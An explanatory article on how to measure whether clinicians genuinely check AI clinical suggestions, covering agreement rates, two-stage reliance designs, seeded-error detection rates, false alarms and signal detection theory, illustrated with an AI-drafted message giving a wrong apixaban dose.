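# Measuring whether clinicians check AI suggestions: agreement rate and detected-error rate

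## What it means for a clinician to check an AI suggestion

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. Older systems compare a prescription with tables of drug interactions. Newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, estimate risks, propose diagnoses and write replies to patients. An AI suggestion is any such output that a clinician must review before it takes effect. Two figures are relevant to whether this review works. The agreement rate is the share of AI suggestions that clinicians follow in ordinary work, and the detected-error rate is the share of deliberately planted mistakes that they catch.

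In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an 82-year-old woman writes through her hospital's patient portal to ask how much apixaban, a blood thinner, she should be taking. A week earlier, her cardiologist halved the dose from 5 mg to 2.5 mg twice a day because her kidney function had declined. An AI system drafts the reply and copies the old dose from an earlier clinic letter. Her physician reads the draft, finds it clear and kind, and sends it. The patient now has written instructions from her doctor to take twice the dose she should, which would raise her risk of bleeding. The log shows only that the draft was accepted without edits, and it would show the same if the draft had given the correct dose.

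### Accepting and rejecting in different systems

Accepting a drafted message means pressing send. With other kinds of decision support it can be harder to say what accepting is.

Prescribing alerts are among the forms of AI suggestion that clinicians see most often. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested medical students on a simulated system that showed a warning after the student entered a prescription. The student could accept the alert by removing the drug, or override it by prescribing the drug anyway and typing a reason. The absence of an alert also amounts to a suggestion that the order is safe, but a prescriber accepts that suggestion by doing nothing, so there is no click to log.

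Imaging software marks a region of a scan or assigns the scan to a category, and the clinician accepts the suggestion by writing it into the report or acting on it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care. To override it, the endocrinologist has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify skipping the biopsy, and is liable if the tool turns out to be right.

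A risk score, such as an estimate of the chance that a patient is developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), does not specify an action, so the hospital has to decide beforehand which action counts as following it, such as ordering a particular blood test within the hour or starting antibiotics. Under such a rule, a physician who examines the patient, thinks she looks well and orders nothing counts as overriding the score, even if he never touched the screen. Diagnostic and treatment advice is more explicit, because the clinician either enters the proposed diagnosis or order or does not. But if a system ranks five possible diagnoses, it is unclear whether a physician who picks the fourth has agreed with it.

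Drafted text is the hardest kind of suggestion to classify, because clinicians seldom accept or reject all of it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, from 2026, covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before they were sent. Researchers commonly measure this editing by edit distance, which is roughly the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the message sent. Edit distance is a poor measure of disagreement. A physician who rewrites the greeting and softens two sentences makes a large edit without changing the dose, whereas changing the dose from 5 to 2.5 is a tiny edit that may prevent a hemorrhage. An override therefore has to mean a final decision that rejects the suggestion or changes it in a way that matters to the patient's care.

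### The parts of a check

To check a suggestion, a clinician has to consult other evidence, compare the suggestion with it, and be able and willing to act if the two do not match. Reading the suggestion carefully is not enough. The physician in the apixaban case could have read the draft three times and found nothing odd, since 5 mg twice a day is a standard dose. The mistake shows only when the draft is compared with the current medication list.

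The evidence needed to check a suggestion may be in the prescribing system itself, as when Lyell and colleagues gave their students a standard drug reference there and told them to follow it wherever it disagreed with an alert. In other cases the evidence is outside the computer. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, give the example of a discharge-planning algorithm that recommends sending home a patient who cannot walk on level ground, with physical therapy to follow at home. The patient's building has stairs at the entrance and more stairs up to the bedroom. If the record does not mention the stairs, a clinician checking the suggestion has to ask the patient about them.

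Omissions need a different sort of search. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that they may be particularly hard to find because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. A doctor who only confirms each sentence of a note will not find an allergy that the note leaves out. She has to start from the visit, or from the rest of the chart, and work out what the note should include.

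Janhonen and colleagues set a demanding standard for how much a clinician must understand about how the software works. They argue that if no person could assess all the factors behind a recommendation in a reasonable clinical time, the tool has replaced the clinician's decision, whatever its vendor calls it. This standard is too strict for a dose, because a physician can see that 5 mg is wrong without knowing why the software recommended it. It is more reasonable for a risk score. No reference book lists one patient's chance of sepsis, so the clinician's independent evidence is an examination and a reading of the chart, which may be less accurate than the score being checked.

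A clinician may have the evidence on the screen and still not compare it with the suggestion. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which some people followed wrong advice after opening all the information they needed to see that it was wrong, an effect called "looking but not seeing". A record of which pages a clinician opened is therefore only weak evidence of a check. It is better evidence that no check took place, since a physician who opened nothing and had no other source for the dose did not check it.

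Checking also involves acting on a mismatch. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who hold that human judgment protects patients only where clinicians have knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical means of intervening. Clinicians who meet these conditions are able to act but may not be willing to, as the thyroid case suggests, where the doctor who disagrees takes on extra work and a personal legal risk. A clinician might notice the discrepancy and trust her own reading but still let the suggestion stand, which has the same effect on the patient as failing to notice.

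### Automation bias and deference

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Lyell and colleagues take their definition from the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, who in 1996 described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Later descriptions stress either the seeking or the processing. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes a clinician who accepts the system's guidance and stops looking for evidence to confirm it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes one who accepts the recommendation and disregards information that contradicts it. These are separate failures. A prompt to open the medication list might help a physician who would otherwise have skipped it, but it would do nothing for one who opened the list,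 saw 2.5 mg and assumed that the list was out of date.

The bias produces omission errors, in which the clinician misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which she follows a wrong recommendation. The apixaban reply is a commission error. According to the US health-research agency AHRQ, people tend to monitor automated systems poorly when those systems are highly reliable, so clinicians may review a better tool's suggestions less attentively. It is not yet known whether fluent AI-written prose makes this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats it as a plausible concern, since assured language can convey more confidence than the content deserves, but none of the studies in that review tested the idea directly.

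A clinician defers when her answer matches the AI's suggestion because she followed it, rather than because she reached the same answer independently. Deference describes a single agreement, whereas automation bias is a tendency in a person. Deference can help a patient, as when a tired resident adopts a correct diagnosis that she would have missed. But her approval adds no protection, since she would presumably have approved a wrong diagnosis just as readily.

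Deference is hard to observe because people can agree with an AI by coincidence. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) report the objection that older measures of reliance, which use the final decision, cannot show whether a person told good advice from bad or merely shared the software's opinion. The objection also applies to shared mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation, physicians who saw a wrong AI diagnosis gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Physicians who never saw the AI's diagnosis matched it in 19 of 47, and the difference was not statistically significant. Hard cases mislead both people and software, so some apparent deference is the same mistake made independently.

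### Four possible outcomes

Whatever the form of support, a suggestion is either right or wrong, and the clinician either accepts or rejects it. The names in the table come from *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), an experiment outside medicine, with a plain description added to each.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects or materially changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion is right** | Appropriate acceptance: good advice used | Underreliance: good advice lost (a false alarm) |
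| **Suggestion is wrong** | Overreliance: the error goes through | Appropriate rejection: the error caught |

A suggestion counts as wrong in the table if any part that matters to care is wrong, so a ten-sentence message with one wrong dose belongs in the bottom row. The standard for right and wrong must be independent of the clinician's own decision, because otherwise every accepted suggestion would count as correct.

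The columns record what the clinician did with the suggestion, which can differ from whether the patient got the right treatment. Raees and Papangelis describe a version that sorts cases by whether the final answer was correct. When only two answers are possible, both schemes sort cases the same way. But a dose has many possible values, so a physician can reject a wrong suggestion of 5 mg and enter 10 mg, which still endangers the patient. A careful count would separate such cases from true corrections.

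The bottom-left cell, a wrong suggestion accepted, matters most because the software's mistake reaches the patient with a clinician's approval. Rejecting good advice can also do serious harm. Some of the students in the prescribing experiment overrode correct alerts and ordered the drug the alert concerned. But an override, unlike the acceptance of a wrong suggestion, leaves a record, often with a typed reason, that a pharmacist or safety committee can review later.

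Ordinary records don't distinguish wrong suggestions that were accepted from right ones, because the log records what the clinician did but not whether the suggestion was right. Approval also changes the record. Once the physician has sent the apixaban message, 5 mg is in the chart under her name, and the next person to look for the dose may take it as confirmation. If the patient bleeds a month later, people may attribute it to her being 82 and on a blood thinner, and not suspect the message. If she doesn't bleed, or follows the label on the new bottle instead, nothing will reveal the error.

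Measuring whether clinicians catch errors therefore requires establishing separately which AI suggestions are wrong. Doctors have long used electrocardiogram machines that print an automatic reading of the heart's rhythm. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong automatic diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. One result was unnecessary drug treatment. Calculating that figure required knowing which readings were wrong, so a count of accepted readings would not have been enough. Asking clinicians how much they trust the software can't replace measuring how often they accept wrong suggestions. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small 2026 pilot with mostly nurses, found that participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in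 the right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

### The clinician as last safeguard

The contents of that one cell matter more because the reviewing clinician is commonly the final barrier against clinical AI errors. AHRQ calls the clinician "the final filter", whether the output is a possible lung cancer on a radiograph, a sepsis warning or a message to a patient. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, guidance for hospital physicians from July 2026, recommends human review as the best way to ensure patient safety and holds the physician ultimately responsible. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further, recommending that a qualified clinician validate every clinically relevant output and take full responsibility for it.

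Developers reason similarly. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* (2026) presents Symptio, a system that questions patients and prepares their medical history for the doctor. Its designers built limits into the software so that safety would not depend on review alone, but they still count the physician's validation as one of its safety mechanisms. According to Toro-Tobon, the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, though he is among those who doubt that clinicians can handle this responsibility.

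An argument of this kind can accept that the software makes mistakes, but it depends on clinicians rejecting most of the wrong suggestions. The bottom row of the table shows whether they do. A hospital that has only its log of approvals knows how many suggestions fell in each column but not how the bottom row divides, so it can't tell an excellent reviewer from one who checks nothing.

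## Agreement rate: what it counts and what it cannot show

The agreement rate, A, is the share of AI suggestions received in ordinary work that clinicians follow in their final decisions. If a hospital's software produces 1,000 suggestions in a month and clinicians follow 960 of them, A is 96%. Researchers who study how people use AI advice use a nearly identical measure called the agreement fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of all decisions that match the system's. Both measures count agreement whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

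### Choosing the denominator

Suppose an inbox tool drafts replies to 1,000 patient messages. Physicians open 400 of the drafts, base their replies on 250 of them, and send 240 of those without changing anything that matters to care. They write the other 750 replies themselves. The agreement rate is 24% of all drafts, 60% of drafts opened, or 96% of drafts used. All three figures are correct, so a vendor could cite the highest and a sceptic the lowest.

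The definition above uses all suggestions, so A is 24% here. A hospital that publishes this figure should also publish the share of drafts that physicians opened, because an unopened draft is evidence of how useful the tool is, not of how carefully physicians check it. Unopened alerts are different, because a physician who prescribes a drug without reading the alert about it has made a decision that goes against the alert, whether or not she knows it.

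A primary-care study shows how much the choice of denominator can matter. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool that comments on clinicians' records during visits to Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians could give each AI response a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and 94.5% of their ratings were positive. But they rated only 12.5% of the 155,450 responses, so about 12% of all responses got a thumbs up. A thumbs up is an opinion, not a decision, but an agreement rate that leaves out unanswered suggestions can likewise be high when clinicians answer few suggestions.

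### Measures that resemble the agreement rate

The override rate equals 1 − A only if every suggestion is either followed or overridden. In the inbox example, a log that records only material edits as overrides would show 10 overrides, or 1%. That looks like near-total agreement, although physicians followed only 24% of the drafts.

The share of drafts sent unedited is usually lower than the agreement rate, since a physician who corrects the greeting and sends the rest has still followed the draft. Edit distance doesn't distinguish a new greeting from a new dose, so Guo, Hu and colleagues examined the changes themselves in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026). They took 200 notes that software had drafted from recorded conversations with patients, compared them word by word with the clinicians' final versions, and found 1,804 insertions, deletions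 and replacements. One example in their coding guide changes "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", a usable dose of an epilepsy drug taken twice a day. Another only shortens "right arm" to "R arm".

Eight coders then classified the edited passages by content. Tests and procedures appeared in 40.0% of them and medications in 27.3%, while changes to terminology (11.6%) and style (7.2%) were less common. So most editing in this sample concerned clinical facts. These percentages can't give an agreement rate, because the sample included only notes that clinicians had edited. Classifying edits also takes judgment, and the coders reached only moderate agreement with one another even after training.

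Guo and colleagues measured that agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance. Applied to a clinician and an AI, it is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is how often the two would match if each gave answers at their usual rates but independently of the other. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each call 5% of scans abnormal. By chance alone they would agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of scans, simply because both usually answer "normal". If they actually agree on 96%, kappa is (96 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or about 0.58.

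Kappa is a useful correction when one answer is much more common than the others, but it doesn't detect deference. A radiologist who copies every AI reading has a kappa of 1, and so does one who carefully reads every scan and always reaches the same answer as the AI.

### The agreement formula

The agreement rate depends on three other quantities: the AI error rate (e), the false-alarm rate (F) and the detected-error rate (D). Right suggestions make up a share 1 − e of the total, and clinicians accept 1 − F of them. Wrong suggestions make up a share e, and clinicians accept the 1 − D that they fail to catch. Adding the two kinds of acceptance gives

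A = (1 − e)(1 − F) + e(1 − D)

Since D comes from planted errors, the formula assumes that clinicians reject the software's own errors at the same rate as planted ones. It also requires every quantity to cover the same set of suggestions. If A covers only the drafts that physicians opened, for example, the error rate has to be for those drafts too.

If an AI makes 10,000 suggestions, 3% of them wrong (e = 3%), and clinicians reject 1% of the right ones (F = 1%), they accept 9,603 of the 9,700 right suggestions. If they catch none of the 300 wrong ones, they accept 9,903 suggestions, and the agreement rate A is 99.0%. If they catch 90% of the wrong ones, they accept only 30 of them, and A is 96.3%. Catching those errors cuts the number reaching patients by a factor of ten but lowers the agreement rate by less than three points.

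| AI error rate (e) | False-alarm rate (F) | Detected-error rate (D) | Wrong suggestions accepted per 10,000 | Agreement rate (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 0% | 300 | 99.0% |
| 3% | 1% | 90% | 30 | 96.3% |
| 3% | 3.8% | 0% | 300 | 96.3% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 0 | 99.0% |
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 95.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 475 | 95.0% |

The last two rows describe a perfect checker and someone who rejects 5% of suggestions at random. The perfect checker rejects exactly the 500 wrong suggestions. The random one also rejects 500, but 475 of those are right, so they accept 475 wrong ones. Both have an agreement rate of 95.0%, so a manager couldn't use it to tell them apart.

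The formula also shows why checking affects A so little. Going from catching no errors to catching all of them lowers A by at most e, which is three percentage points when the software is wrong 3% of the time and half a point when it is wrong 0.5% of the time. The agreement rate therefore becomes a weaker measure of checking as the software improves. But a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate lowers A by almost a point. Doctors who dislike a tool's wording, or whose clinic has different customs from those the tool assumes, can lower A to 96.3% without catching any errors, as in the third row.

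High agreement also does not show that clinicians are failing to check. The fourth row has the same 99.0% agreement as the first, but in the fourth the software is more accurate and the clinicians catch every mistake.

If a hospital knows from an independent audit what share of suggestions is wrong (e), it can use A to calculate an upper limit on the detected-error rate, D. Caught errors are a subset of all overrides, so D cannot exceed (1 − A) / e. If 3% of suggestions are wrong and the agreement rate is 99.5%, clinicians have rejected at most a sixth of the errors. However, the log doesn't contain e, and a high override rate doesn't show that clinicians are catching any errors.

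People may also use advice differently without getting better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations' effect on following the advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If advice is right more often than not, people will make more appropriate decisions just by following it more often.

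### Recording the clinician's own answer first

To distinguish deference from independent agreement, a study needs to establish what the clinician would have decided without the AI. The two-stage design records her own answer, shows her the suggestion, and then records her final answer. It comes from research on human advice, where, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains, a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do with the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a design like this.

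A first answer also lets researchers ask how well the clinician and the AI could have done together. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares the results of people using an AI with those of the person alone, the AI alone, and the best possible combination of the information in both predictions. A clinician may do better with the AI than without it and still fall well short of that best combination.

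The simplest measure built on the design is the switch fraction, which is the number of cases in which the person changed her answer to match the AI, divided by the number in which the two disagreed at first. *Why not both?* (2023) found that switching was a stronger indicator of reliance than agreement. But the switch fraction does not show whether the switches were wise.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes measures that do take this into account. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four outcomes these measures are based on. For example, a radiologist checking 1,000 scans for fractures might be right on 90% of them alone, and the AI on 95%. If they make their mistakes independently, they would disagree at first on 140 scans, which might divide as follows.

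| First answer | AI suggestion | What she does | Outcome | Scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance | 57 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her answer | Incorrect self-reliance | 38 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her answer | Correct self-reliance | 36 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Incorrect AI reliance | 9 |

Relative AI reliance is the share of the clinician's mistakes that she corrects when the AI is right, here 57 out of 95, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share of her right answers that she keeps when the AI is wrong, here 36 out of 45, or 80%. Ideally both would be 100%.

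A colleague with the same accuracy might side with the AI in 45 of the 95 scans where it is right and in 21 of the 45 where it is wrong. Like the first radiologist, he switches 66 times, so his switch fraction is also 47%. If both keep their answers when the AI agrees with them, they also have the same agreement rate, 92.6%. But he gives up 21 right answers, while she gives up 9. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate at which people adopt good advice by the rate at which they adopt bad advice. This ratio is 3 for her and about 1 for him, which means that he follows the AI about as readily when it is wrong as when it is right.

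These calculations leave out the 860 scans on which the radiologist and the AI agreed from the start. Her final answer would have been the same whether she studied the AI's reading, glanced at it or ignored it, so von Felten and colleagues hold that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the first answer already matches the advice. But both were wrong on 5 of the 860 scans, and those errors would reach the patient without affecting either measure. Relative self-reliance therefore differs from a detected-error rate, which counts every planted error, including those the clinician would have made herself.

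The four outcomes also don't cover every case when there are more than two possible answers. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people recruited online had to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. If a participant chooses influenza, the AI suggests dengue and the patient has a cold, none of the four outcomes applies. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* counts following such advice as overreliance because it did not improve the answer. This is reasonable, but it makes results from different studies harder to compare.

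For doses, risk estimates and other numbers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 20%, the AI gives 40%, and she settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she kept her first estimate, and 1 means she adopted the AI's figure. The weight is negative if she moved away from the AI's figure and undefined if her first estimate equalled it. Like the switch fraction, it measures the AI's influence, whether that influence was good or bad.

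If nobody recorded clinicians' first answers, a comparison group can partly replace them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed several earlier datasets. For those without first answers, it compared the decisions of people who saw the AI's advice with those of a group who did not. A hospital could do much the same by switching the tool off for some clinicians. This method estimates the average effect on a group, so it can't identify which individuals defer to the AI. Recorded first answers can help identify them, though having to commit to an answer first may make clinicians more careful than usual.

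### Pathologists who changed their answers

Most evidence from two-stage experiments comes from people without relevant expertise, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis covered. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the proportion needed for one kind of DNA test.

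The second round produced 560 AI-supported assessments. In 67 of them, the expert switched to the AI's side of the 25% line. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake, and 38 overturned a correct judgment. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%.

That rate measures how often AI-supported assessments went wrong in this way, but it understates how often experts gave in to a wrong AI. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so following it could not have cost the expert a correct answer, and those where the expert was wrong to begin with. All 28 experts saw the same images, so if the AI was on the wrong side of the line for 5 of the 20, there were 140 assessments with wrong advice, and the 38 switches would be 27% of them. If the experts' first answers were right in 100 of those 140, the rate would be 38%. These counts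 are hypothetical, but removing the irrelevant cases can only raise the rate. Including those cases also makes studies harder to compare. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% is in line with the 6% to 11% in an earlier review, but similar percentages of all cases could hide very different responses to wrong advice if some of the AI systems erred more often than others.

The count of 38 may also be too high. Estimating tumor cells by eye is imprecise, and an expert who said 23% in the first round might have said 27% two weeks later without AI. Some of the 67 switches may be ordinary variation of this kind, but it is hard to say how many without a group that repeated the task unaided.

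The experts' numerical estimates show more AI influence than their switches do. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1 but ignores the direction of movement, and found an average of 0.51. Only 12% of assessments crossed the threshold toward the AI, but a separate statistical model gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44, compared with 0.55 for the expert's first estimate. The size of an error may also matter as much to a pathologist's patient as its frequency. There were 19 harmful switches both with and without the countdown, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without.

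Even with the harmful switches, the AI improved the experts' estimates on average. A log of final answers would show neither the switches nor the improvement.

### Flags in the Nairobi clinics

The Penda Health study took place in live care. Its tool, AI Consult, read the record as the clinician filled it in and returned a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a serious concern, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing but could leave the decision unchanged. The system therefore had the clinician's entry from before the signal as well as the final one, which gave the study something like a two-stage design.

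Korom and colleagues compared clinicians randomly assigned to work with or without the tool, across nearly 40,000 patient visits. For those without it, the software still ran and stored its signals, but nobody saw them. Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last signal in any category was red. This rate resembles an override rate but counts visits rather than individual suggestions.

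At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so visits ended in red about as often when clinicians could see the warnings as in the silent group, where they could not. A manager looking only at clinicians with the tool might have concluded that they were heeding the warnings, because most of their visits did not end in red. After Penda made the software more reliable and began coaching clinicians, the rate fell to 20% among those with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

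An unresolved red signal is also ambiguous. According to Korom and colleagues, the clinician may not have seen it, may not have read it, or may have rejected it on purpose. One infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a recheck of the child's breathing. This was early in the rollout, when alerts did not display reliably and the system did not yet track acknowledgments, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Counting this case as an override would assume that the clinician saw the alerts and rejected them.

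Besides the log, the study had independent grading. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool, or even that the study concerned one. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. These grades are evidence that the clinicians' care, at least as documented, was better. A falling "left in red" rate is not evidence of this, because it shows only that clinicians were meeting the software's criteria.

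Korom and colleagues also used the grades to test the signals. Physicians found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits whose final treatment signal was red, 54.0% of those that ended in yellow and 33.6% of those that ended in green. The colors therefore tracked treatment errors, but agreement with the software did not guarantee good care, since a third of the green visits still contained an error. Physicians also found no meaningful treatment error in nearly a third of the red visits, so an unresolved warning was not always a failure. For the choice of tests, the error rate did not differ detectably by color. A clinic that pushed its staff to clear red signals about tests would have raised agreement, but there is no sign in these data that it would have reduced errors.

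When two physicians graded the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, and the graders saw only the notes, so some of the apparent improvement could come from better documentation. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and helped write it.

The physicians also graded whole visits rather than each signal together with the clinician's response, so their grades can't show how often clinicians followed bad advice.

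## Detected-error rate: planting known errors and counting what is caught

A hospital can't work out how often its clinicians catch bad AI advice from the number of mistakes they corrected, because nobody has a list of the mistakes they missed. Suppose physicians corrected 12 wrong doses in AI-drafted messages last month. Those 12 could be all the wrong doses the software suggested, or 3% of 400. Changes in the count are also hard to interpret. If corrections fall to four after a software update, the software may have improved or the physicians may have stopped checking.

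Auditors can find the software's errors by rechecking its suggestions, but this takes a lot of work when errors are rare. To find 40 errors, they have to recheck about 1,300 suggestions if the software is wrong 3% of the time, and 8,000 if it is wrong 0.5% of the time. They will also miss some errors, probably the subtle ones that clinicians miss too, which makes the clinicians' detected-error rate look higher than it is.

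Seeding makes the search unnecessary. Someone deliberately places a known mistake in a suggestion and records where it is and what the right answer would be. If a hospital seeds 40 errors and clinicians catch 10, the detected-error rate is

D = seeded errors caught / seeded errors reviewed = 10 / 40 = 25%

The denominator should include every draft with a planted error that a physician opened, even if the physician sent it after two seconds. It should exclude drafts that no physician opened, because nobody had a chance to catch those errors, but the hospital should report how many there were.

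### What counts as catching an error

When a suggestion contains a mistake, a clinician may notice it, report it, correct it, and put right the decision that affects the patient. A test should score these separately. In the case of the reply with the wrong apixaban dose, they would look like this:

| Outcome | In the apixaban case | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Error noticed | The physician sees that 5 mg conflicts with the medication list | Her own account, soon afterwards |
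| Error reported | She tells a colleague or the team that runs the software | A message or incident report |
| Error corrected | She changes the dose or discards the draft | A comparison of the draft with what she sent |
| Decision put right | The patient receives instructions to take 2.5 mg twice a day | The final message, checked against the right answer |

A busy physician may correct a dose without telling anyone, so counting only reported errors would make her look careless. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into similar steps. In its example, a radiologist detects a wrong AI output, judges that it puts the patient at risk, decides to override it and changes the report. If the report goes out unchanged, any of these steps could have failed, and each failure needs a different remedy.

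In the detected-error rate, a planted error counts as caught if the clinician identifies it and then stops or corrects it. Noticing the error without acting on it is not enough, but she doesn't have to report it. Some cases are still hard to score.

A physician can remove an error by luck. If she finds the apixaban draft too long, she might replace it with two sentences telling the patient to follow the label on her new bottle. The wrong dose is gone, but this should not count toward the detected-error rate, D, because the physician never noticed it and might keep the sentence that contains it next time. To recognise such cases, someone has to ask her soon afterwards what she changed and why. Asking "Did you notice the wrong dose?" would be useless because it gives away the answer. If 14 of 40 seeded errors disappeared from the final messages but physicians could explain only 10 of the changes,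 D is 25%, and the hospital can report separately that 35% of the errors never reached a patient.

Another case is a doubt that someone voices but no one acts on. A resident remarks to a senior colleague that the dose looks high, gets no reply and sends the message anyway. She noticed the error and arguably reported it, but she did not stop it, so it does not count toward D. The results should still list such cases separately, because teaching her to spot wrong doses would not help. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that it is not enough for an overseer to seem to have influence, and give the example of an overseer whose workplace ignores what she does by default. The resident may be in that position. If her colleague had listened and held the message back, the error would count as caught by the two of them together.

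A clinician can also replace one mistake with another. Suppose the physician changes 5 mg to 2.5 mg but writes "once a day" instead of "twice a day". She caught the seeded error, so it counts toward D, but the patient is now told to take half the daily dose needed. If this happens in 2 of the 10 cases that physicians caught, D is still 25%, but only 20% of the decisions end up correct. The second figure matters more for the patient, so a hospital should publish both.

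### Counting false alarms

A physician who rejects every AI suggestion has a detected-error rate of 100%, even though she has checked nothing and has also rejected all the good suggestions.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the same flaw in memory research. People study 25 faces, and a researcher later shows them the same 25 and asks whether they recognise each one. Someone who always answers "yes" scores 100%, even if they remember none of the faces. The solution is to mix in 25 new faces, which the encyclopedia says researchers still forget to do surprisingly often.

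In a test of clinicians, clean cases take the place of the new faces. These are suggestions known to be correct, and they give the false-alarm rate:

F = correct suggestions rejected or wrongly changed / correct suggestions reviewed

The same scoring rule has to apply to cases with planted errors and to clean cases. If a hospital counts a voiced doubt as a detection, it also has to count a voiced doubt about a clean case as a false alarm. Otherwise, a clinician could improve her score by voicing doubt about every case. Clean cases also need careful checking beforehand, because if one contains a real mistake that the test's designers missed, a clinician who spots it will be scored as raising a false alarm.

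Two reviewers might each catch 60% of seeded errors, while one rejects 5% of correct suggestions and the other rejects 40%. If they behave the same way in ordinary work, and 30 of every 1,000 suggestions are wrong, each will catch 18 of the 30, but the first will also reject about 49 correct suggestions and the second will reject 388. The first reviewer's objections would then be right about a quarter of the time and the second's about one time in 23, so colleagues would have reason to discount the second reviewer's objections.

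Subtracting F from D gives 55 percentage points for the first reviewer and 20 for the second, which puts them in the right order. But as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, subtraction mixes a person's ability to tell two kinds of thing apart with her general readiness to say "yes". Signal detection theory measures the two separately.

### Signal detection theory

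Psychologists first applied the theory to perception, for example to whether a listener could hear a faint tone against background noise. It suits any task in which a person sorts uncertain evidence into two categories. Here the categories are wrong and right suggestions, and "yes" means rejecting a suggestion as wrong.

Each suggestion leaves the reviewer with some doubt. Wrong suggestions cause more doubt on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, since some mistakes look plausible and some good advice looks odd. The reviewer rejects a suggestion when her doubt passes a threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she will catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. To catch more errors without more false alarms, she has to make the groups overlap less, for instance by looking at better evidence.

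The theory turns this into two numbers by assuming that doubt follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve in each group and that the two curves are equally wide. The unit is the standard deviation, which describes the curves' width. The curve for right suggestions is centered at 0, the curve for wrong ones is centered at d′ (read "d-prime"), and the threshold is at t.

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, because half the curve lies below its center, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Spreadsheets can calculate it. F is the part of the first curve that lies above the threshold, so z(F) = −t. D is the part of the second curve above the threshold, so z(D) = d′ − t. Subtracting one from the other eliminates the threshold:

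d′ = z(D) − z(F)

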